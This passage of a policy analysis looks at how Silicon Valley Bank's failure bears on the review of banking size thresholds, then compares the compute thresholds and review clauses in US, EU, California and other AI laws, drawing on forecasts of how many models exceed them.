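American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* instead blames inflation and the Federal Reserve's own rate increases. Michelle Bowman, then a Federal Reserve governor, said in a June 2024 speech that there was no evidence that capital had contributed to the failure (ABA Banking Journal, 2024). After becoming vice chair for supervision, Bowman hired the consultancy Starling to carry out a new review and announced its first findings in September 2026. According to NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026), Starling found that supervisors knew or should have known about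 the bank's weaknesses by March 2022. It found that they hesitated because they thought it safer to do nothing unless they were certain, and because it was unclear who could decide. Starling concluded that the 2018 changes had not caused the delay.

Neither reviewer was neutral. Federal Reserve staff wrote the 2023 review of their own institution quickly and under Michael Barr, who wanted stricter rules. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), lawmakers objected that Starling appeared to have close ties to Randal Quarles, the architect of the 2019 changes, and that Bowman had voted for those changes. The Federal Reserve hasn't released Starling's full report. *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026) describes the preliminary findings as an assessment of what three earlier government reviews concluded. The findings therefore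 add a new judgement more than new evidence.

The reviews also disagree with each other less than the politicians who cite them do. Starling's finding is about why supervisors were slow. Even if the tailoring rule had no effect on their speed, it could still have left the bank with too few liquid assets.

The estimates in the table support part of each reading. Even if the bank had met the liquidity rule exactly, it would still have faced a run far faster than the 30 days the rule assumes. Long-term government bonds count as liquid assets, so the bank could have complied and still lost money on them. Its largest unrealised losses, about $15 billion, were on bonds it had said it would hold to maturity, and the earlier capital rule did not count those losses either. But the estimates apply the old rules to a balance sheet that the bank had built under the new ones. If the old rules had stayed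 in force, the bank would have had to hold more liquid assets from the start, and nobody can say how its customers would have behaved.

A fixed requirement would also have depended less on supervisors' willingness to act. Under the liquidity rule, a bank that falls short must notify its regulator, and if the shortfall lasts three business days, the bank must submit a plan to correct it. If supervisors avoided acting unless they were certain, as Starling found, such a requirement was more useful than the people who wrote it had assumed. The old rules probably wouldn't have stopped the run of March 9, but they might well have forced the bank to deal with its weakness months earlier.

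### Raising the lines again

The *Letter to Prudential Regulators on Indexing* (2026) reminded the agencies that they had promised in the 2019 rule to re-evaluate its thresholds periodically. Seven years after the rule, the thresholds were still $100 billion, $250 billion and $700 billion. In June 2026 two bank associations asked for an immediate update followed by automatic indexing (ABA Banking Journal, *ABA, BPI urge Fed to modernize regulatory tailoring thresholds*, 2026). A Senate bill would also promote indexing, Williams reported in September (*Sen. Britt to introduce GOP-led indexing bill*, 2026).

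The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) acted first, indexing some of its thresholds to inflation from January 1, 2026. In June it proposed raising the threshold at which its own rule requires banks to plan for failure, from $50 billion to $100 billion.

The Federal Reserve was working on a larger change, according to Reuters' *US Fed plans to raise bank oversight thresholds, sources say* (2026). It would raise the $700 billion threshold to nearly $1 trillion and the $100 billion threshold for some requirements to about $150 billion. Only Congress can change some other thresholds, including the $100 billion threshold for stress tests. According to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*, Bowman testified on December 1 that the Federal Reserve was still developing a proposal to adjust fixed-dollar thresholds every five years.

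The index used to adjust a threshold has to match what the threshold stands for. Christopher Waller, a Federal Reserve governor, argues for nominal GDP, the size of the economy in current prices, because a bank's systemic importance depends on its size relative to the economy, according to the ABA Banking Journal. His argument is good if the threshold is meant to reflect the damage a bank's failure would do. But Reuters reports that indexing to GDP would give thresholds of about $960 billion and $150 billion, increases of 37 and 50 percent. A single index would raise both thresholds by the same percentage, so at least one figure must include rounding or a policy choice.

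Indexing the threshold to GDP would not have solved the problem at Silicon Valley Bank, which was the kind of depositors and bonds it had. The original $50 billion threshold would have risen to about $87 billion in 2022, when the bank had more than twice that in assets.

Regulators have partly acknowledged this by changing the requirements as well as the thresholds. In March 2026 they proposed that banks with $100 billion to $700 billion in assets count most unrealised gains and losses on available-for-sale bonds in their capital, phased in over five years, according to Orrick (2026). Bowman has also accepted that a bank's activities could justify moving it to a stricter or lighter tier, as Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026) notes.

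### Costs that arrive every year and costs that arrive once

Banks told Reuters that crossing $100 billion can cost them tens of millions of dollars a year. The work by Alvero and colleagues is a reason to treat such figures with caution. But suppose that 20 banks each spend $30 million a year on requirements they don't need. Together they spend $600 million a year, and each can document its share. The FDIC first estimated that Silicon Valley Bank's failure cost its insurance fund about $20 billion, so the requirements would pay for themselves if they prevented one such failure every 33 years, even without counting the wider damage.

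A reviewer who examined the higher threshold in 2021 would have found savings and no failures. Silicon Valley Bank was then profitable and growing fast. The harm from exempting it from stricter rules appeared over three days, almost five years after the law passed, and only because interest rates had risen sharply. If rates had stayed low, the threshold might still look like a success.

The official review of banking rules isn't designed to correct for this. A 1996 law requires the three federal banking agencies to review their regulations at least every ten years to identify any that are outdated, unnecessary or unduly burdensome. They completed the last review in 2017, a year before Congress raised the threshold, and expect to finish the current one in 2027. GAO's *Bank Regulatory Reviews* (2026) found that the agencies rely on public comments, have no documented procedure for deciding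 which rules to change, and have not built cost-benefit analysis into the process. GAO recommended that they address these problems, and the agencies neither agreed nor disagreed.

Under the 1996 law, the agencies must preserve safety while they reduce burdens, but they don't have to look for dangerous banks that a threshold leaves out. They could therefore complete the 2027 review without examining any bank below the threshold.

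## Compute thresholds in AI law and the reviews those laws require, 2023 to 2026

Unlike the 1996 banking law, several laws that set compute thresholds for AI models require officials to reconsider the threshold itself. The laws differ on who reviews it, how often, and whether it may be lowered as well as raised. They also differ on which models the threshold is meant to select, so reviewers in Brussels and Sacramento could look at the same models and reach opposite conclusions.

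### The executive order of October 2023

In October 2023, Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations of training compute. A company developing a general model above that threshold had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, its safety test results, and how it protected the finished model from theft. The order targeted "dual-use foundation models", general models that could seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health, for example by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon.

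The order also set two other thresholds. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, reporting began at 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower, presumably because the drafters thought that even a fairly small one could be dangerous. Owners also had to report any computing cluster that could perform 10^20 operations a second. A cluster at that threshold would take about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations at its full theoretical speed, or about a month at 40 percent of that speed.

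All these numbers applied only until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, which it then had to update regularly and could make looser or stricter. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports and kept the figure of 10^26. It had not finished the rule when Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, so the threshold lasted less than 15 months and was never reviewed.

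Other lawmakers had already started to copy the number. California's legislature put it in a 2024 bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed partly because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as large ones. In 2025 he signed a narrower law with the same threshold.

### The EU's presumption

The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold but treats it as less decisive. Holistic AI's *Classification of General-Purpose AI Models as General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* reproduces Article 51, which puts a general-purpose model in the systemic-risk category if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. The developer of a systemic-risk model must test it, reduce its risks to the public, report serious incidents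 and protect the model against theft.

Because the threshold creates only a presumption, the Commission can correct individual mistakes on both sides of it. The developer of a model above 10^25 floating-point operations may argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risks, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risks if the model has equivalent capabilities or impact. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

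Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission must consider when deciding whether to designate a model: the number of parameters, the training data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output the model handles, its test results, its reach among businesses and its number of registered users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once it is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The Commission could, for example, designate a single model that was trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, does almost as well on tests as the leading models and has 40,000 such users. Lowering the threshold to 5 × 10^24 FLOP would also cover that model, but it would cover every other model trained with more compute than that, including ones that hardly anybody uses.

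A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months. The Commission must also keep an up-to-date public list of systemic-risk models, which lets outsiders check how it uses its designation power.

Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because of algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware. The Commission can raise or lower the threshold through a delegated act, which does not require a new law. The Parliament or the Council can block the act within three months and can extend that period by another three. The Commission has no deadline and largely judges for itself when a change is necessary. Whether it should raise the threshold now is disputed.

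The target in Article 51 rises as the leading models improve. If the leaders use 5 × 10^25 FLOP one year and 5 × 10^26 three years later, a new model trained with 10^25 has a fifth of their compute at first but only a fiftieth later, when it is much less likely to match them. Better algorithms don't necessarily change this. If every developer learns to get the same results from a tenth of the compute, small models become more capable, but so do the leading ones, and the order stays the same. Under the EU's definition, algorithmic progress is a reason to lower the threshold only if developers with little compute catch up with the leaders.

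The Act's general review clause, Article 112, requires the Commission to assess every year whether to change the lists of high-risk AI uses and banned practices, but this assessment doesn't cover the compute threshold. It was the only duty under the article that had fallen due when the Commission carried out its first review in May 2026. The Commission must evaluate the whole Act by August 2029, four years after the duties for general-purpose models began to apply. Until then, it will review the 10^25 threshold only if it chooses to, and its record suggests that it evaluates laws mainly when it is legally obliged to.

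### California's yearly review

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. The California Department of Technology, which must review the law's definitions, lists them on its website. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a frontier developer is anyone who has trained one or begun to. Frontier developers must publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Large developers must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

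The total includes later modifications. If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then spends another 2 × 10^25 teaching it to write software, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model is a frontier model. Without this provision, a developer could stay below the threshold by dividing the training into stages. The definition of a frontier developer seems to exclude companies that only adapt someone else's model, because it covers only those who have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. A start-up that spends 10^22 operations adjusting a much larger model would not become a frontier developer.

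*Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, published by Public.Law, requires the Department of Technology to assess recent evidence by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, and to recommend to the legislature whether and how to update the definitions of "frontier model," "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer." "Frontier model" should apply to models at the frontier of AI development, "frontier developer" to developers who are themselves at the frontier, and "large frontier developer" to frontier developers that are well resourced. The department may recommend broader or narrower definitions but can't change them itself.

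The department has to take five considerations into account:

1. Similar thresholds in international standards and in federal law or guidance. It must align with a federal definition as far as this is consistent with the purposes of California's law.
2. Input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies.
3. Whether developers can tell before they train or release a model that the law will cover them.
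4. How simple it is to work out who and what the law covers.
5. Whether people other than the developer can verify the answer.

A number such as training compute does better on the last three than a test of what a model can do. A developer can plan the size of a training run but may not know what the model can do until it is trained. Compute does less well on outside verification, since anyone without the developer's records can only estimate the total. Counting later modifications also makes early answers less certain, because a developer planning a run of 9 × 10^25 operations may not yet know how much further training the model will get.

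None of the five considerations covers how many models the definition misclassifies, so the department has to find that out under its general duty to assess recent evidence. If it concentrated on the five, it could recommend keeping a threshold because the threshold is simple and predictable, without establishing whether it still identifies frontier models.

The department asked the public for input through an online form and said it would review only what it received before June 1, 2026. That left seven months to write the report, but nobody could comment on models released in the second half of the year. The department will have to consider those models on its own if it wants its evidence to be recent. State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, a page in the state's register of agency reports, listed no report as of August 7, 2026.

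California's legislators knew that the definition might leave out dangerous models. They wrote in SB 53's opening findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may need further legislation. If a dangerous model falls below the threshold, the definition may therefore still be serving the purpose the legislature gave it, but the legislature may need to change that purpose.

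### New York, Utah and South Korea

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also uses 10^26. The version the legislature passed in June would have covered some smaller models too, if a developer had spent more than $5 million distilling them from a frontier model, meaning training them to reproduce what the larger model does. Distillation can give a smaller model much of the larger one's ability with a fraction of the compute, so this provision would have covered models the threshold was likely to miss, without lowering it for everyone. Hochul and the legislature then agreed on amendments that moved the law closer to California's.

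Utah's bill HB 286 combined a compute threshold of 10^26 operations with California's revenue threshold of $500 million. It passed a House committee with no votes against but died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, leaves its compute threshold to a presidential decree, which sets it at 10^26 operations. The decree also adds conditions about how advanced a system is and how seriously it could affect people's lives and safety. The government can amend a decree without going back to the legislature, so it could raise or lower the threshold fairly quickly.

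### Section 3(f) of the FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would create federal duties similar to California's. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. It has one compute threshold and two tiers based on money, measured over the previous 36 months.

Any developer that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations would have to publish reports on its models and report critical incidents. A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending would also have to publish a safety plan and pay for a yearly audit. A developer with revenue above $5 billion and more than $10 billion in spending would need a licensed outside body to assess its safety work continuously. Daniel Parshall, who directs the Canary Institute for AI Policy, estimates that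 this top tier would contain about five companies.

The spending test corrects a flaw in an earlier draft. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* (Parshall, 2026) points out that the draft relied on revenue alone, so a well-funded company with nothing to sell could have trained frontier models without having any duties. California's law has a milder version of this gap. A company with no revenue still counts as a frontier developer if it trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, but it avoids the heavier duties however much it spends.

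Section 3(f), on changing the thresholds, would require a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, to set each one at the level most likely to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and exclude those that don't. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with certain weapons, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

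This is a better target for a reviewer than "the frontier" because it covers both kinds of error and describes the target group without mentioning compute. Experts could in principle test a sample of models on both sides of the threshold and judge which ones present such a risk.

The Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds and publish a decision with reasons at least every two years. But the review has to determine only whether an increase is warranted, and the bill allows the Under Secretary only to increase the thresholds. Even if evidence showed that dangerous models fell below 10^26, the Under Secretary could not lower that threshold under this section.

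This restriction looks odd because the bill's own list of factors includes progress in algorithms. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 2 × 10^26 operations to produce when the bill becomes law, and better methods halve that number every year. By the first review, two years later, it takes only 5 × 10^25, so the right threshold for this capability has fallen.

Falling training costs, by contrast, may be a reason to raise the threshold. If a chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, 10^26 operations cost about $139 million. Chips that do twice as much for the same money reduce this to about $69 million, so more companies can afford to exceed the threshold, and some of them may train models that present no catastrophic risk. An Under Secretary who could only raise the threshold would have to consider both developments but could act only on the fall in costs.

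### Arguments for and against a raise-only power

None of the supporters quoted in Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying* directly defends allowing officials only to raise the threshold. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, comes closest when he praises the bill for focusing on the handful of companies at the frontier and leaving everyone else alone. A raise-only power protects that choice, because an official could exempt more developers but couldn't add ones that Congress had left out.

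A respectable principle supports this. Schauer observed that extending a rule seems to claim more authority than narrowing it, and a company that has never had to deal with a regulator can fairly claim that elected legislators should decide when that changes. Leaving the decision to legislators also helps companies plan, since a start-up that intends to stay below 10^26 could raise money knowing that only a new law would bring it under the act.

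Officials had to raise the export limit on computers repeatedly because it had become unenforceable. A duty to report on training would not have that problem, so the export limit is a weak precedent for raising the reporting threshold. Supporters of an increase have to base their argument on the burden that reporting places on developers who pose no serious risk.

That burden would be fairly light for most of them. A developer with little money and a model just above 10^26 operations would have to file only model reports and incident reports. If audits or outside assessments proved too expensive for some companies, the Under Secretary could raise the revenue and spending thresholds and leave the compute threshold alone.

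Raising the compute threshold would also narrow the bill's emergency power. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The same 10^26 threshold defines a frontier model for this purpose. If it rose to 3 × 10^26, a model trained with 2 × 10^26 would no longer be subject to the emergency power or the reporting duties. The summary mentions no way to designate a model below the threshold, so the bill seems to lack an equivalent of the EU's remedy for individual models the threshold misses.

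Parshall wants Congress to reverse the power so that the compute threshold can be lowered rather than raised. This would help if dangerous capabilities keep requiring less compute, but if many harmless models passed 10^26, the regulator would have to keep covering them until Congress acted. The bill's criterion concerns both missing dangerous models and covering harmless ones, so a power to move the threshold in either direction would fit it better than a power to move it in only one. Congress could keep some control by giving itself time to block a reduction, as the European Parliament and Council can with a delegated act.

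A one-way power might not even serve the people it is meant to help. Suppose the Under Secretary raises the threshold to 3 × 10^26 and finds two years later that this was a mistake. With a two-way power, the Under Secretary could restore the old threshold by regulation in perhaps a year. The bill doesn't say whether the Under Secretary could withdraw an earlier increase. If that isn't allowed, the mistake would last until Congress corrected it. A careful official who can't undo increases has good reason to delay them, including ones that would probably have been right.

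The review would also have trouble finding misses. According to Parshall, the bill gives the new office no budget and no power to demand documents, and Section 5's assessments would cover only the largest developers. The public could submit incident reports, which might occasionally concern a smaller model, but a regulator that hears about smaller models mainly by chance will find few misses. If the law requires it to say only whether the threshold should go up, it has little reason to look for more.

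### Where the bill stands

Congress has not passed the bill. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that on July 23 the House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined package of AI bills might reach the floor in December.

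Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. A new Congress meets in January, and any bill that hasn't passed by then has to start again.

The July version of the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. Its sponsors aimed this at the laws of California, New York and Illinois. Under that version, a state that noticed dangerous models below the federal threshold probably could not cover them either, which makes a federal threshold that only goes up much harder to defend.

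Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on November 19 Trahan released a summary of a new version under which more protective state laws would remain in force. California could then keep or adopt a lower threshold than the federal one. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November, and the final wording of Section 3(f) may differ from the July version.

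### The same number under different purposes

California and the FRONTIER Act use the same number for different purposes. Suppose there are only four large models, and experts have tested them all and agree on which are the most capable and which present a catastrophic risk.

| Model | Training compute | At the frontier | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 5 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
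| C | 2 × 10^26 | No | Yes |
| D | 4 × 10^25 | No | No |

A threshold of 10^26 covers models A, B and C. That is the right result for the FRONTIER Act, since only those three present a catastrophic risk. For California, the threshold wrongly includes C, which is no longer at the frontier, so the Department of Technology could reasonably recommend raising it to 3 × 10^26. The EU's threshold of 10^25 covers all four models, so it wrongly includes C and D if the target is models that match the most advanced.

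Now suppose another developer uses better methods to train a fifth model, E, with only 6 × 10^25 operations, and E is as capable and as dangerous as C. There is evidence that capable models of roughly this kind already exist. The federal bill's threshold of 10^26 now misses a dangerous model, and the Under Secretary can't lower the number to correct this. California's threshold makes no new error, because E isn't at the frontier either, and the case for raising that threshold is as strong as before. The EU's threshold now wrongly includes a third model.

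The statute says that the definition should apply to models at the frontier of AI development, and in its findings the legislature treats dangerous models behind the frontier as a matter for later laws. A reviewer in California could read "frontier" more broadly, to include every model that could cause a catastrophe, because the chapter as a whole is about catastrophic risk. Even on the narrower reading, the department has to decide how far the frontier extends. If it extends far enough to include C, it also includes E, which is just as capable. The 10^26 threshold then correctly covers C but misses E, which would give the department a reason to recommend lowering it, for example to 5 × 10^25, instead of raising it.

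Because of the duty to align with federal definitions, if Congress passed the July version and the Under Secretary later raised the federal threshold, California's department would have to consider doing the same, but only as far as this was consistent with the state law's purposes. Two governments can set the same 10^26 threshold for different reasons, so their thresholds may no longer match after either government's first review.

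| Law | Number | Stated target | Who reviews it | How often | Permitted direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked January 2025) | 10^26 | General models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health | Commerce Department | Regularly, with no fixed interval | Up or down |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 | Models that match or exceed the most advanced | European Commission | When necessary | Up or down |
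| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Models at the frontier of AI development | Department of Technology, which advises the legislature | Every year | Up or down |
| FRONTIER Act (bill, July 2026 version) | 10^26 | Models and developers that present catastrophic risk, and no others | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | At least every two years | Up only |

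## Too many models above the line: the case for raising compute thresholds, 2024 to 2026

When EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, only four known models had used more than 10^25 FLOP. Reviewers first worried that training runs were growing so fast that ordinary models would soon fall under rules meant for a few. Heim and Koessler defended compute in 2024 as a first filter. They argued that regulators should use compute to choose which models to examine, then use tests of each model to decide which precautions its developer must take. Some wrong inclusions are tolerable under this approach, because a developer can drop precautions that turn out to be unnecessary. But every model above the threshold must be tested, which becomes expensive when there are hundreds.

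Heim and Koessler gave reasons for moving a threshold in either direction. Regulators might lower it as algorithms improve, or raise it as computing gets cheaper or if they learn that models just above it are fairly harmless. The right level also depends on how many people want to misuse AI and how well society can withstand that misuse.

### Forecasts for 2025 to 2028

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would exceed each threshold. They projected the compute available for all AI work, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year, an average of two estimates (3.4 and 6.3) with three times as much weight on the lower one. They assumed 40 percent of it would go into training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in the following two years. Then they divided the training compute among models of different sizes, following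 the pattern of 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for instance, about 90 percent went to models within a factor of ten of the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra. They ran the simulation 1,000 times with varying assumptions. The table gives the median number of models released by the end of each year, with the 90 percent range in brackets.

| End of year | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
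| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

Based on these medians, raising the threshold tenfold delays growth in the number of models above it by about two years. The number of models above 10^26 at the end of 2026 is about the same as the number above 10^25 at the end of 2024, and the number above 10^27 reaches a similar level in 2028.

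Kumar and Manning's method reproduces the actual counts for 2020 to 2023, but this is a weak test because they fitted it to data from those years. Its figure of 23 for the end of 2024 is better evidence because it is close to the 24 found by the research institute Epoch AI, although Kumar and Manning had supplied the method with the size of that year's largest model.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in a slow scenario and 80 in a fast one. The estimate of 30 is close to Kumar and Manning's 24, but both forecasts extrapolate from Epoch AI's database, so anything missing from it would distort both.

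Neither forecast shows how many models the EU's rules will cover. As Kumar and Manning point out, the totals include Chinese models that may never reach the EU market and older models that the rules may not reach. The totals also leave out companies that modify someone else's model and might take on duties as a result.

### Nine models or fifty-five

Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly known models that it estimates used at least 10^25 FLOP. The newest are from mid-2025, so the total is almost certainly higher now. Epoch AI thinks another 22 models are probably below the threshold, but it can't rule out that they reach it.

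Epoch AI describes nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and 10 as speculative. A reviewer who accepts only the high-precision estimates will count nine models, while one who includes every model that might be above the threshold will count 55. The counts differ this much because many developers don't publish how much compute they used. Where they disclose a model's size and training data, Epoch AI can apply the usual formula. Otherwise it often works backwards from test scores, assuming that models with similar scores needed roughly similar compute.

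Epoch AI tested the second method on models whose compute it knew and found that the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For the Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 instead of the correct 7.9 × 10^24, which wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold. The method also fails for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which score higher partly because they do more computing while they answer. For those models, Epoch AI relies on what the developer could afford and which earlier model the developer probably started from.

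Even good estimates leave doubt near the threshold. Epoch AI treats the most reliable figures in its wider database as accurate within a factor of three. If the nine high-precision estimates are equally accurate, a model needs an estimate of at least 3 × 10^25 to be confidently placed over 10^25. Only four qualify: Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and Llama 4 Behemoth, and xAI's Grok-2 and Grok-3.

Developers must notify the European Commission when a model crosses the threshold, so the Commission is better placed than outsiders to count these models. It could settle much of the argument about numbers by publishing how many notifications it has received.

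### The advice to move to 10^26

In October 2025, the Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, published an external study of the threshold by Erben and colleagues, whose opinions were their own and not the Commission's. They advised using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because better algorithms make it increasingly difficult to track a fixed level of capability by compute. They thought a threshold of 10^25 would cover too many models, including earlier ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and recommended 10^26.

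Erben and colleagues also recommend reviewing the threshold twice a year, based on three indicators: how many models it covers, how much more capable recent models are, and how much more efficient algorithms have become. Frontier training compute doubles roughly every six months, so a regulator would have to choose a threshold that will still work by the next review. They suggest publishing the likely range of future thresholds, because developers often spend two to six months on a training run and need to plan ahead. They admit that they would probably have given different advice a year earlier, which is another reason for frequent reviews.

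The proposed threshold of 10^26 would not serve its aim for long. In Kumar and Manning's median forecasts, it covers seven models at the end of 2025 and 24 at the end of 2026, so it covers between 10 and 20 models for only part of one year. The reviews of the threshold therefore matter more than the first increase. The evidence for any particular threshold is also thin. Erben and colleagues' own projections of how many models would exceed 10^25 between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007.

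They write that the scheme would fail if developers stopped training larger models and instead improved existing ones with further training that uses little compute. Capabilities would then rise while compute hardly changed, so no compute threshold could single out the most capable models, and lowering the threshold would only bring in many others. Erben and colleagues saw no sign of this across the industry, although they noted that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used about 20 percent of the compute for its R1 model on later training.

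The other danger is that algorithms improve faster than training runs grow. New models could then outperform older ones trained with far more compute, and the regulator would have to lower the threshold to catch them. Erben and colleagues treat lowering it as a last resort and would rather the Commission use its other powers, such as designation, for capable models below the threshold.

### Up for the frontier, down for a fixed capability

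The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. A threshold that keeps the same distance from the frontier has to grow at the same rate:

10^25 × 5 × 5 = 2.5 × 10^26 after two years

Now suppose that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability sixfold a year. A threshold meant to catch every model with that capability has to fall:

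10^25 ÷ 6 ÷ 6 ≈ 2.8 × 10^23 after two years

| | Follows the frontier | Follows a fixed capability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10^25 | 10^25 | 1 |
| After one year | 5 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 30 |
| After two years | 2.5 × 10^26 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 900 |

The sixfold rate is much less certain than the fivefold one, because experiments at the scale of the largest models are too expensive to run. But even if the requirement fell only threefold a year, the second threshold would still drop to about 1.1 × 10^24.

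A threshold meant to track the most advanced models, as under Article 51, should rise over time, while one meant to track a particular dangerous capability should fall as that capability takes less compute to reach. After two years at 10^25, the threshold is 25 times too low for the first purpose and 36 times too high for the second.

A lower threshold would also bring in obsolete models. At the sixfold rate, a new model that uses 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP is as capable as a two-year-old model that used 10^26. A threshold low enough to cover the new model would also cover two-year-old models that used 10^25, which are much weaker. Erben and colleagues suggest that a regulator might have to add a condition on training date. This would exclude many of the wrongly covered models but complicate the rule.

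The danger posed by a given capability can also change over time. If software companies use AI to find and repair their own security flaws, a model that can find the same flaws becomes less useful to an attacker. A reviewer could then reasonably lower the threshold more slowly than efficiency alone would justify, or even raise it.

### Thresholds that follow the largest model

A relative threshold moves with the largest or most capable systems of the day, so nobody has to keep amending the number. A regulator could, for example, identify the largest known training run every three months and cover any new model that uses at least a tenth as much compute. Epoch AI lists the training run for xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would give a threshold of about 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

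The advantage of a threshold set relative to the largest model is a steady workload. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028 will be within a factor of ten of the largest in training compute, with 90 percent ranges extending from 6 to 35. Their medians for the fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP imply about 32 new models in 2026 and 48 in 2028.

The disadvantage for developers is that they can't be sure which duties will apply. Suppose a company plans a run of 6 × 10^25 when the threshold is 5 × 10^25, and hires staff to meet the rules. If a competitor then announces a run of 10^27, the threshold rises to 10^26 and the company has paid for work that the law no longer requires. It would be more harmful if the threshold fell and covered a company that had planned to stay below it. That wouldn't normally happen, because a threshold tied to the largest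 run so far can fall only if somebody corrects the estimate of that run.

The leading companies would also gain influence over who is regulated. Erben and colleagues warn that these companies might time their disclosures to move the threshold. In the same example, the company with the 10^27 run could announce it early to exempt its own smaller models, or keep it secret so that the rules still covered its competitors. Basing the threshold on the trend among several frontier models would reduce the effect of any one announcement, although the same few companies would still supply most of the data.

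Kumar and Manning add that the choice depends on whether risk comes from a model's absolute compute or from its position relative to others. A relative threshold suits the EU's definition, which compares models with the most advanced ones. It is much less suitable for a law about catastrophic risk, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon doesn't become safe when another company trains a larger one.

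### The dispute over the EU's number

In a paper dated January 20, 2025, the French government urged the Commission to update the threshold by August 2, when the duties for general-purpose models would start to apply (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025, *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*). Germany also pressed for an increase. Both governments wanted to ease the burden on local firms (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). France had an obvious interest, since Epoch AI puts two models from the French company Mistral at 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25, and a threshold of 10^26 would have left both models below the line.

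Industry wanted 10^26 as well. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, asked the Commission to make the change before August 2025 if possible and to let developers rely on capability tests instead of compute. It also objected to counting later training toward a model's total compute. A small company that slightly modified a model just below 10^25 could push it over the threshold and take on duties meant for the largest developers, even though the change had hardly affected the risk.

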